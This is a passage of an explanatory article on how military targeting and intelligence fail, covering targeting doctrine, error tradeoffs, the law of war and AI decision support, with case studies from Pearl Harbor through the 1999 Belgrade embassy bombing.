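# Failures of military targeting and intelligence, before and after AI decision support

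## How does a military choose a target, and what counts as a failure?

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. It relies on intelligence, meaning information that analysts have collected and interpreted, which is often incomplete, old or ambiguous. Armed forces have repeatedly struck people and places they mistook for something else, and failed to find the targets they were looking for. Since about 2017, some have used machine learning software, which derives its own rules from examples, to help find, rank and check targets. Whether this software prevents the older mistakes or repeats them faster depends a good deal on where in the targeting process they arise.

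### One building in the targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the manual for targeting when several American services operate together. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. Its targeting cycle has six phases, which can overlap and repeat: the commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, staff match weapons to those targets, the commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Other countries divide the cycle differently, but the order of the work is much the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national versions into four phases.

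In an invented example, an enemy army repairs radar parts in a two-storey warehouse beside a railway yard. A satellite photographs the yard, an intercepted call mentions a delivery, and an informant describes guards in uniform. An analyst combines this evidence and concludes that the army uses the warehouse. The conclusion covers both the building's location, which is fixed, and its use, which will change.

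The warehouse then goes into the target database, the official record of sites from which staff later draw strike lists. US regional commands maintain these databases for their areas and tie them to their war plans. The warehouse's entry has an identification number and an electronic folder for images, analysis and legal notes. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with the code of the responsible organisation can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the database. Other analysts with the right permissions can submit a nomination or a change request, which the responsible organisation reviews. This guards against careless edits, but the person who notices a change at the warehouse may be unable to correct the record. A record is stale if it was once true but nobody has updated it since the site changed.

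When war comes, analysts add detail to the folder and put the warehouse on a list of candidates. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet it by checking whether the folder describes the building's function correctly, but vetting is optional and its result does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, arguing that vetting everything would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. A board then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders stating when forces may open fire). A military unit can then nominate the validated warehouse for attack in a given period, and it competes with other nominations for aircraft and bombs.

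Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. If the building is listed, they must have it taken off the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it. Its absence from the list means only that nobody has listed it. Some places are listed for political reasons, so an attack on a listed place is not always a violation of law, as a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) states.

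Specialists then choose a weapon and prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is an earlier edition of the instruction that US commands follow for this work; the later edition is classified. The estimate is not supposed to decide by itself whether to strike, and if the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate also depends on the building's recorded use being correct. If the file describes a radar workshop but the rooms are full of patients, the estimate can be calculated correctly and still be wrong, and better modelling of the blast would not fix the error.

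A military lawyer advises, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Before the attack, the force also needs positive identification, which means establishing that the object is a lawful target to the standard of certainty set by the rules of engagement. The American manual places this step in the execution phase, when sensors fix the target's position. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO text, holding that this timing applies only to targets that appear during operations. For a planned target such as the warehouse, the American steps on the day of the attack mostly confirm earlier decisions. A pilot who sees the right roof at the right coordinates has confirmed the building's location much better than what the building is used for.

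After a strike, analysts carry out battle damage assessment, judging what the weapon hit and with what effect. They estimate the physical damage, then the loss of function, then the effect on the wider system, such as the enemy's radar network. A photograph of a collapsed roof will count as a hit whether or not enemy forces were still inside. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that the US apparently did not check its estimates of civilian casualties against the actual numbers after a strike. It quoted an analyst who considered statistics comparing the two both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual outcomes differ.

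### What shrinks when time is short

The warehouse is a planned target because staff knew about it and scheduled an attack. The US military calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting handles targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A target of this kind may be a known site that was not on the day's list, or something nobody expected, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. The crew and the headquarters follow a shorter sequence: finding the object, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing and clearing an attack, carrying it out, and assessing the result.

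On paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still call for validation, a check of the no-strike list, a collateral damage estimate and an approval, all in the step before the weapon is released, but each is less thorough. The Joint Chiefs accept that the file may hold less detail than a planned target's, as long as the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. If the aircraft that detects the object can also attack it, coordination and approval may be "much abbreviated", and one aircraft can in principle do everything from detection to the first damage report. The people who first thought they saw a launcher may then be the same people who confirm it. For the most urgent targets, the commander can also decide in advance to accept more risk to civilians, for instance to destroy weapons of mass destruction quickly.

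Planned strikes get more checks than strikes on targets of opportunity, but they are not necessarily safer, because the evidence behind them may be years old. The evidence for a target of opportunity is fresh, but there is little time to question it. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross points out that militaries have recognised "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

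### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a civilian or civilian object wrongly marked as a military target, such as the warehouse if the file still lists it as a workshop after the army has left. A false negative is a real military target or threat that the analyst or system misses, such as the workshop after the army has moved it into a bakery across town. People may then be shot down with the help of a radar repaired there.

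The two kinds of error are linked because evidence comes in degrees and someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts examine 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military, and score each by how suspicious it looks. With a low threshold, they correctly mark 18 of the 20 military buildings but also mark 49 of the 980 civilian ones, or 5 per cent. If they raise the threshold without any new evidence, they mark only 10 civilian buildings but miss 8 military ones instead of 2.

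| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings found (of 20) | 18 | 12 |
| Military buildings missed | 2 | 8 |
| Civilian buildings wrongly marked (of 980) | 49 | 10 |
| Share of all marked buildings that are civilian | 73% | 45% |

The last row shows that with the low bar, nearly three-quarters of the marked buildings are civilian, even though the error rate among civilian buildings is only 5 per cent. This happens because the base rate, the share of things examined that are what the searchers are looking for, is just 2 per cent. There are so many civilian buildings that even a small error rate among them produces more false finds than real ones.

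Better evidence can avoid this tradeoff by reducing both errors at once. A second independent source or a week of watching can distinguish the workshop from the clinic, but gathering that evidence takes time and sensors that another target may need. Without better evidence, setting the threshold of certainty for a strike means choosing who bears the risk, and commanders set that threshold differently in a war for survival than in a small operation far from home.

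An air strike can kill civilians without being a false positive. A bomb can hit the workshop it was meant to hit and also kill people in the street outside, and the commander may have foreseen and accepted those deaths. Critics can still condemn that decision, but identification did not fail. If the forecast was two deaths and the strike killed thirty, the collateral damage estimate failed.

### Where the error enters

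Suppose the army left the warehouse three years ago, a charity opened a clinic in it, and a bomb has just destroyed the building. This could have happened in four quite different ways.

In one case, the attacking side never collected the evidence. Satellites were being used elsewhere, the informant had fled, and the attackers had not looked at the railway yard since the army moved out.

In other cases, analysts collect the evidence but misread it. For example, recent images show vans at the loading door and men carrying crates. An analyst who has read the old file assumes the crates are army deliveries, but they contain medical supplies.

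Someone may also have had the correct information, but it didn't reach the people who chose the target. For example, an analyst in another agency might have spotted the clinic's sign and sent a change request that was still waiting when staff drew up the strike list. Drone video that nobody watched is the same kind of failure, because the evidence existed but the commander didn't have it.

Finally, the decision-maker may have had the evidence and ignored it. For example, the agencies may have reported during vetting that the building's function was uncertain, and the commander went ahead anyway, as American procedure allows.

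Real cases can combine several of these failures, and the boundaries are not always sharp, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. More sensors help when nobody was looking, but they don't help with a change request stuck in a queue, and they can make misreading more likely if the same number of analysts must review ten times as many images. False negatives happen in the same four ways. For example, the launcher in the tunnel may never have been photographed, or a commander may have chosen not to believe the report that mentioned it.

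### Error and the law of war

An attacker has three main duties that bear on error. The first, distinction, is to attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a civilian building that becomes a military objective when troops occupy it and may stop being one when they leave. A building's legal status can therefore change after its entry in a target database was last reviewed.

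Proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The rule is codified in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions (Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The duty of feasible precautions requires attackers to do what they practically can to avoid harming civilians, and the ICRC adds that they must base decisions on information from all available sources.

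"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to the moment of decision, so an honest mistake and an unlawful attack can look alike from outside. Suppose three commanders each destroy the clinic. The first relied on a careful and recent file that happened to be wrong, and that attack may well be lawful. The second never asked how old the file was, although checking would have taken an hour, and may have breached the duty of precautions without wishing anyone harm. The third knew about the patients and had no military reason to strike, so that attack is unlawful. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the target folder, the date of its last review, the vetting answers and the damage estimate, much of which is usually secret.

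States also disagree about what a military objective is. The United States includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, although the treaty definition does not explicitly mention them. The side that ordered a strike on such an object may consider it a success, while a lawyer who reads the treaty more narrowly may consider it an attack on civilian property. For studying error, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker correctly identified the object.

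### What an AI decision-support system is

An AI decision-support system uses machine learning to find, rank or describe possible targets or plans, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC contrasts such systems, which work on probability, with traditional decision-support software, which follows rules written by programmers and gives the same output for the same input. A machine-learning system identifies a missile by how closely an object resembles the things labelled "missile" in its training data. This makes it useful where nobody can write down a rule, but makes it harder for the user to find out why it gave a particular answer.

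An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun describe two differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. First, autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can help throughout the targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. Second, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

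The American Patriot air-defence system can be switched between a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets on its own.

How much safety human review provides is disputed. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the view that software errors are tolerable because a person will catch them. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, they argue that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Their objection holds even for a conscientious reviewer. If software ranks 200 buildings and an officer has time to study only the top 20, the officer can reject any of those but will never see the evidence on the other 180.

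## Why does intelligence fail when the evidence exists?

Only one of the four ways an error can enter starts with missing evidence. Scholars have studied the other three mostly through surprise attacks and mistaken national estimates, because governments hold inquiries into these and publish at least some of the findings. The intelligence work in such cases is much the same as in targeting, since people collect fragments, decide what they mean and send the result to someone who has to act.

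### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American codebreakers could already read Japan's top-secret diplomatic messages, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared.

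Wohlstetter distinguishes signals, which point to the event that is coming, from noise, which points to other events or to none. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, this looks like preparation for bombing. At the time, however, Japanese consulates in other ports were also reporting on ships, and some officers in Washington thought the five areas were only meant to shorten the cables. Other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and a series of false alarms had made the Americans less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

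Historians can easily pick out the signals because they know from the attack which ones to look for. An analyst before the attack lacks that knowledge, and collecting more material may not help, since new sources add noise as well as signals.

Sometimes the absence of a signal is itself evidence. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese carriers stopped transmitting, and naval intelligence officers in Hawaii, who had lost track of them, supposed they were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a probability model to the case and concluded that people at the time misinterpreted the silence, which carried considerable information. Their model updates the chance of each possible attack as evidence arrives and also accounts for the damage the attack would do, so even an unlikely attack can justify a warning.

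Noise explains intelligence failures well when the true signals are faint or few, but less well in the case of Israel in 1973, when an army was massing in plain view.

### What Israel believed about Egypt in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Israeli Military Intelligence, the army branch responsible for warning of war, had held for years that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Conception".

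The belief was originally well founded. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser, was spying for Israel and had supplied documents showing that Egypt's leaders did think this way. But the Conception went out of date in the autumn of 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided not to wait for the weapons. He planned a limited war in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under cover of anti-aircraft missiles.

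An alarm in the spring of 1973 strengthened it. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took costly precautions against an attack that Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, considered unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. When Egyptian forces massed along the canal that autumn, his analysts called the movement an annual exercise. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote twice in the first days of October that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior didn't pass the papers up the chain of command. Soviet advisers' families then left Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which the exercise did not explain, but Military Intelligence still considered war improbable. Late on 5 October, Marwan told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Israel began to call up its reserves only hours before the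 attack started.

The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, reported in April 1974. It blamed the persistent faith in the Conception and Zeira's assurance that he could give the army enough notice to mobilise. In the commission's account, Israel had collected the intelligence it needed but analysed it wrongly. The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and several other officers, but cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan of direct responsibility. Many Israelis did not accept that the ministers were blameless, and Meir resigned within a fortnight.

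### How an expectation absorbs the evidence

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) uses experimental psychology to explain why capable people hold on to a belief like this. The book collects articles Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One of its starting points is that people are not conscious of most of what happens in their own minds, so an honest analyst can fail to notice that an expectation has shaped how they interpret a report.

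In one experiment, psychologists showed people blurred pictures of familiar things and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with the blurriest version needed a clearer picture to recognise the object than people who started with a less blurred one, because they had formed an early guess and had to discard it first. An analyst who has followed a country since the first vague reports is in a similar position, and a newcomer may sometimes see a change sooner.

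Another experiment tested whether more information helps. Eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of past races using 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts about the horses. On average their accuracy stayed the same, but they became steadily more confident. The experiment was small and horse racing differs from war, but the result is a reason not to treat an analyst's confidence as a measure of accuracy.

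Heuer's remedy is for the analyst to list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help the analyst choose between them, however dramatic it looks. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. In the 1973 case, the troops at the canal fitted both an exercise and a war, so their presence could not show which was coming. The departure of the Soviet families fitted an exercise badly, so it deserved much more weight.

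Robert Jervis, a political scientist, partly defended the analysts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that nobody can interpret evidence without some expectation, and that scientists also keep a well-supported theory when a single result contradicts it. Confirmation bias, reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, is therefore hard to distinguish at the time from a reasonable reluctance to change one's mind. It is easier to identify when people count evidence against a belief as evidence for it, as they did over Iraq.

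### Curveball and the laboratories that did not exist

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, and they also said it had mobile plants for making them. Investigators found neither after the invasion. This was a false positive, the opposite of the errors of 1941 and 1973. The fullest public account is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

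Almost all the information about the mobile plants came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identifies his handlers as Germany's intelligence service. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to a branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he would refuse to speak to them.

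Nobody on the American side established whether Curveball was who he claimed to be. The defence officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether the reports were credible. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. The WMD Commission agreed with an earlier Senate inquiry that the officials' view of their role was a serious lapse, because someone can tell a plausible story without having had access to the events it describes.

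Early signs cast doubt on Curveball. An American who met him for a medical test in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001, his handlers described him as "out of control" and could not find him. Another foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, while still believing that much of his reporting was true. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. American analysts dismissed this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis might have put the wall up temporarily to deceive them.

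The analysts treated other missing evidence the same way. In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile units were well hidden. The commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the units might not exist.

A failed search for the trailers should never raise an analyst's confidence that they exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst is 80 per cent sure they exist, and that each search has an even chance of finding them if they do. One failed search should reduce the analyst's confidence to 67 per cent, and a second to 50 per cent. Very good concealment would only make these drops smaller.

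In the autumn of 2002, a German representative told the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the German service, over lunch, that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny saying so. The chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the case rested on other sources as well. At a meeting in December, one of his officers argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether to trust Curveball. A summary memorandum listed reasons to believe him and played down the division's doubts.

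On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. The division chief later said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, beforehand and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. Both men disputed his account. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

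Curveball, an Iraqi defector, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons labs. Travel records later showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed. Satellite images also showed a wall blocking the route he said the labs used. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

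The October 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had each provided one report. One of the three took back his story in October 2003. Another was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and defence officials had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. They did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts who found the report had to remember the warning. By July, analysts were using his claims again.

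Reports from several unconnected sources are stronger evidence than repeated reports from one source. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory exists, and a defector is three times as likely to describe one if it does. One report raises the chance to 43 per cent. Four reports from unconnected people raise it to 95 per cent, but four from the same person repeating himself leave it near 43 per cent.

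American analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several, because CIA reports did not usually show this. Allied services also exchanged reports while hiding their sources' identities, so a claim could pass from one service to another and come back looking like independent support. The WMD Commission considered this circular reporting one reason why Western agencies seemed to agree about Iraq. According to the Acronym Institute's account of Lord Butler's 2004 review, British officials later had to withdraw, as unreliable, their claims that Iraq had recently produced biological agents.

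Senior officials who read the daily briefing had a similar problem. Repeated items on one subject could feel like fresh confirmation even if they all came from the same source. When one official asked a follow-up question, the answer went out as another briefing item, and other officials might take the number of items as a sign of the subject's importance.

The error also spread to other subjects. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons reversed that drift, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgement on another and leaving out the doubts attached to the first.

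Better satellite coverage made it falsely appear that activity was increasing. Imaging of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and satellites began to photograph ammunition depots that they had rarely covered before. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they interpreted the additional pictures of trucks and movement as additional activity. Similar mistakes are possible wherever people interpret data without knowing how it was gathered.

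Whether leaders pushed the analysts towards their conclusion is disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing their judgements because of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, argued that the sudden change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The interviews are good evidence against explicit orders, but weaker evidence against a general sense of what superiors wanted to hear, which an analyst might not notice or admit. The commission also recorded that analysts leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face the weapons, and that the estimate did not disclose this.

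### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. Some 5,500 attackers entered Israel and broke through the border fence in 114 places, according to the Israeli army's findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. Israeli planners had expected an invasion through at most eight points, the German broadcaster DW reported from the same inquiries in 2025.

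The main misconception was that Hamas did not want war. Israel's policy also distinguished Hamas from Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and avoided targeting Hamas operatives during rounds of fighting between 2021 and 2023. The belief supported this policy by giving Israel a reason not to provoke Hamas, and each quiet month then seemed to confirm the belief.

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, uncovered Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, and analysts wrote a report on it in 2022 under the name "Jericho Wall". A sergeant in the unit, identified only as "V", later warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper", she wrote in an e-mail quoted at the start of a study by IDA, an American defence research institute.

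The plan did not reach some of the people who could have moved troops. *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, an article by the Israeli news site Ynet about a classified army inquiry, reports that nobody briefed Shlomi Binder on the plan while he was head of operations. According to Ynet, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the report two weeks into the war. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and, with no new intelligence, took no further measures. People familiar with those discussions said commanders might have asked for more troops had they known Hamas had been developing the plan for years. Nobody can test that claim, and some of the people making it may have reputations to protect.

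Officers received at least five warning signs on the night before the Hamas attack of 7 October, according to the army inquiry described in Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. In the best-known sign, 45 Israeli SIM cards gradually came into use in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, which began at 6:29 a.m. Agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, dismissed this because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported from the agency's findings. At 4:30 a.m. the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration. The offices of the prime minister and defence minister were also told during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake the ministers.

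The comparison with the previous year may have been more misleading than it looked. Ynet reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 but put it off. If the earlier SIM cards were part of those preparations, the "false alarm" that reassured the agents was a real sign of a postponed attack. This is an inference from two separate reports, but it illustrates how unreliable the record of past alarms can be, because an alarm looks false whenever no attack follows, whatever the reason.

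Hamas also left the sensors little time to detect the attack. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that the order reached Hamas's elite fighters only around 4 a.m., during prayers in the mosques, and that they then attacked above ground instead of entering the tunnels. Ynet quotes someone who recalled that the border had been so quiet that there was nothing to put in the daily report. Like the silence of the Japanese carriers, this quiet could have meant either peace or an enemy preparing in secret.

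In November 2025, a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the army's investigations. It concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, and that professional analysis of the high-quality information the army already had could have prompted an alert, according to Israel National News. The committee also found that the army's investigators often lacked expertise and, in key inquiries, focused too narrowly on particular hours, Ynet reported. All of these inquiries examined soldiers and intelligence officers. The government had still not opened a national inquiry when the army disciplined senior officers later that month, DW reported, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had argued that a state commission would be biased. The published record therefore covers officers' mistakes much better than ministers' mistakes.

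### Why every remedy has a price

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the major cases, he wrote, the data were usually available, and the worst mistakes most often came from the leaders who received the intelligence. Leaders dismiss correct estimates or have too little time to study them. Their beliefs and wishes also influence the questions they ask analysts, so Betts considered it a mistake to separate intelligence failure from policy failure.

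The later cases support Betts only in part. Powell spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but CIA officials did not tell him about the most doubtful source. Nobody had shown Halevi the plan, so he could not have dismissed it. In both cases, the failure happened before the intelligence reached the leader. Collection also mattered more in Iraq than Betts's general claim implies, because the agencies had few sources of their own and did not question the one they relied on most. His point about policy fits October 2023 better, since Israel's restraint towards Hamas is hard to separate from its belief that Hamas wanted calm.

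Betts's argument about remedies has held up better. A country that responds to a missed attack by warning sooner, on less evidence, will raise more false alarms. If it faces one surprise attack in ten years and its analysts raise a false alarm on only one quiet day in a hundred, they will raise about 36 false alarms in that time. Each may call workers away from their jobs and frighten the enemy into mobilising too, and after a dozen, few commanders will respond to the next. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces the false alarms but leaves less time to prepare.

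Assuming the worst might have prepared Israel for the 1973 attack, but in 2002 it contributed to American analysts' false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Sharing information more widely would have helped the Israeli operations chief, but it would have helped the American analysts less, because the WMD Commission observed that most of them already thought the same thing. After 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence created a department to argue against the prevailing view, and the department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. Betts had warned that an official devil's advocate can become a ritual, since everyone knows that the person is paid to disagree.

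His conclusion can sound like an excuse for the agencies, but the WMD Commission still faulted them. It conceded that they could probably not have discovered that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons, but held that they "should have been less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. Some of the faults it found were easy to fix. The Defense Intelligence Agency has since begun to reissue a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached, so that analysts no longer have to remember it. This would not have overcome the belief that Iraq had weapons, but it would have removed one of the four sources that seemed to confirm it.

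## How were the wrong places and people struck before AI?

Unlike a surprise attack, an air strike that hits the wrong people seldom leads to a large outside inquiry. The force that carried it out usually investigates itself and often publishes little. Five American strikes between 1991 and 2021 caused enough outrage that officials had to explain them in public. In each case the weapon hit what the crew aimed at, and the mistake was about who or what was there.

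### The Amiriyah shelter, Baghdad, 1991

At about 4:30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, in the fourth week of the American-led air war against Iraq, two laser-guided bombs struck a concrete building in Amiriyah, a middle-class district of western Baghdad. The first reportedly hit an air vent and weakened the structure. The second went through the roof and exploded inside, where hundreds of civilians were sleeping. Iraqi officials first said 310 people had died, including about 130 children, but Iraq later reported 204 deaths to the United Nations. A chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the toll at 200 to 400.

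The Americans knew that Iraq had built the building as an air-raid shelter in the 1980s, but they believed it had since become a military command bunker. Middle East Watch's *The Bombing of Iraqi Cities* (1991) collects the reasons that military briefers gave at the time. They said that people involved in the construction work had told the Americans about the conversion, and that analysts had seen little activity there until two or three weeks before the strike, when they intercepted military communications and noticed soldiers around the building. Officials also mentioned military trucks, the limousines of Iraqi leaders, barbed wire and a camouflaged roof. In its *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the US Department of Defense again cited the barbed wire and camouflage, and added armed guards. The department said that Iraqi officials had let selected civilians,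 apparently the families of officers who worked in the bunker, sleep on the level above the command centre, and that the coalition did not know they were there.

On this account, the analysts correctly identified a military target, but the collateral damage estimate failed because nobody knew that civilians were inside. If there was no command centre, the building was a false positive. The public evidence does not settle whether there was one. Fawzi Muhtasseb, a Jordanian shopkeeper whose wife and five children died in the building, told Middle East Watch that it was a public shelter with a sign outside and that he never noticed any military use. A European journalist who went up to the roof after the attack found no camouflage paint. But RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, recorded an unnamed former resident of the neighbourhood who supported the American version. Human Rights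 Watch, the parent organisation of Middle East Watch, complained later in 1991 that the Pentagon had still not released any photographs or intercepts.

Even if the American account was right, somebody should have checked whether civilians were still using the former shelter. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that civilians might have gone in after dark, "when we weren't up there looking". Human Rights Watch replied that the families also had to come out in the morning. Muhtasseb's family had been going in at about 5 p.m. and leaving at about 7 a.m. since the first days of the bombing. As far as the public record shows, analysts searched for and found signs of military use, but did not search separately for signs of civilian use.

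A Baghdad hospital director told American visitors that the shelter had been reserved for important people until about 30 January, when the authorities admitted local residents. American analysts began to notice more activity there at roughly the same time, and some of it may have come from the residents. Nobody has shown that the analysts misread the residents' arrival, and their presence would not account for the intercepted communications.

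Middle East Watch also argued that the law required a warning before an attack on a former civil defence shelter. The United States had not joined the treaty that contains this rule. Whether or not it is legally required, a warning can protect people whom the attacker's surveillance has missed.

### The Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff.

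Two official accounts describe the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in detail. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the text of the American diplomat Thomas Pickering's briefing to the Chinese government, and the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is George Tenet's statement to a congressional committee. The CIA did not normally assemble target folders on its own. The intended target, a procurement directorate, was the only one the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

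The agency had the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps that officers consulted showed the directorate. One officer therefore estimated its position with a method the US military teaches for locating distant points in the field. The maps did show two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings across the street grid to Bulevar Umetnosti and transferred the house numbers along them. This works only if parallel streets use the same numbering, and in New Belgrade they did not. The method led to a building about 300 metres from the right one.

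This was the first error, and several checks then missed it. CIA staff reviewed the proposed target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. The target folder included no caution about the method, so the military reviewers assumed that the coordinates were reliable and concentrated on the target's military value, the choice of weapon and the risk to nearby buildings. Staff at the US European Command compared the coordinates with those in a database. Because an analyst had entered the database coordinates from the same faulty work, the comparison could have caught a typing error but could not have shown that the building was the wrong one.

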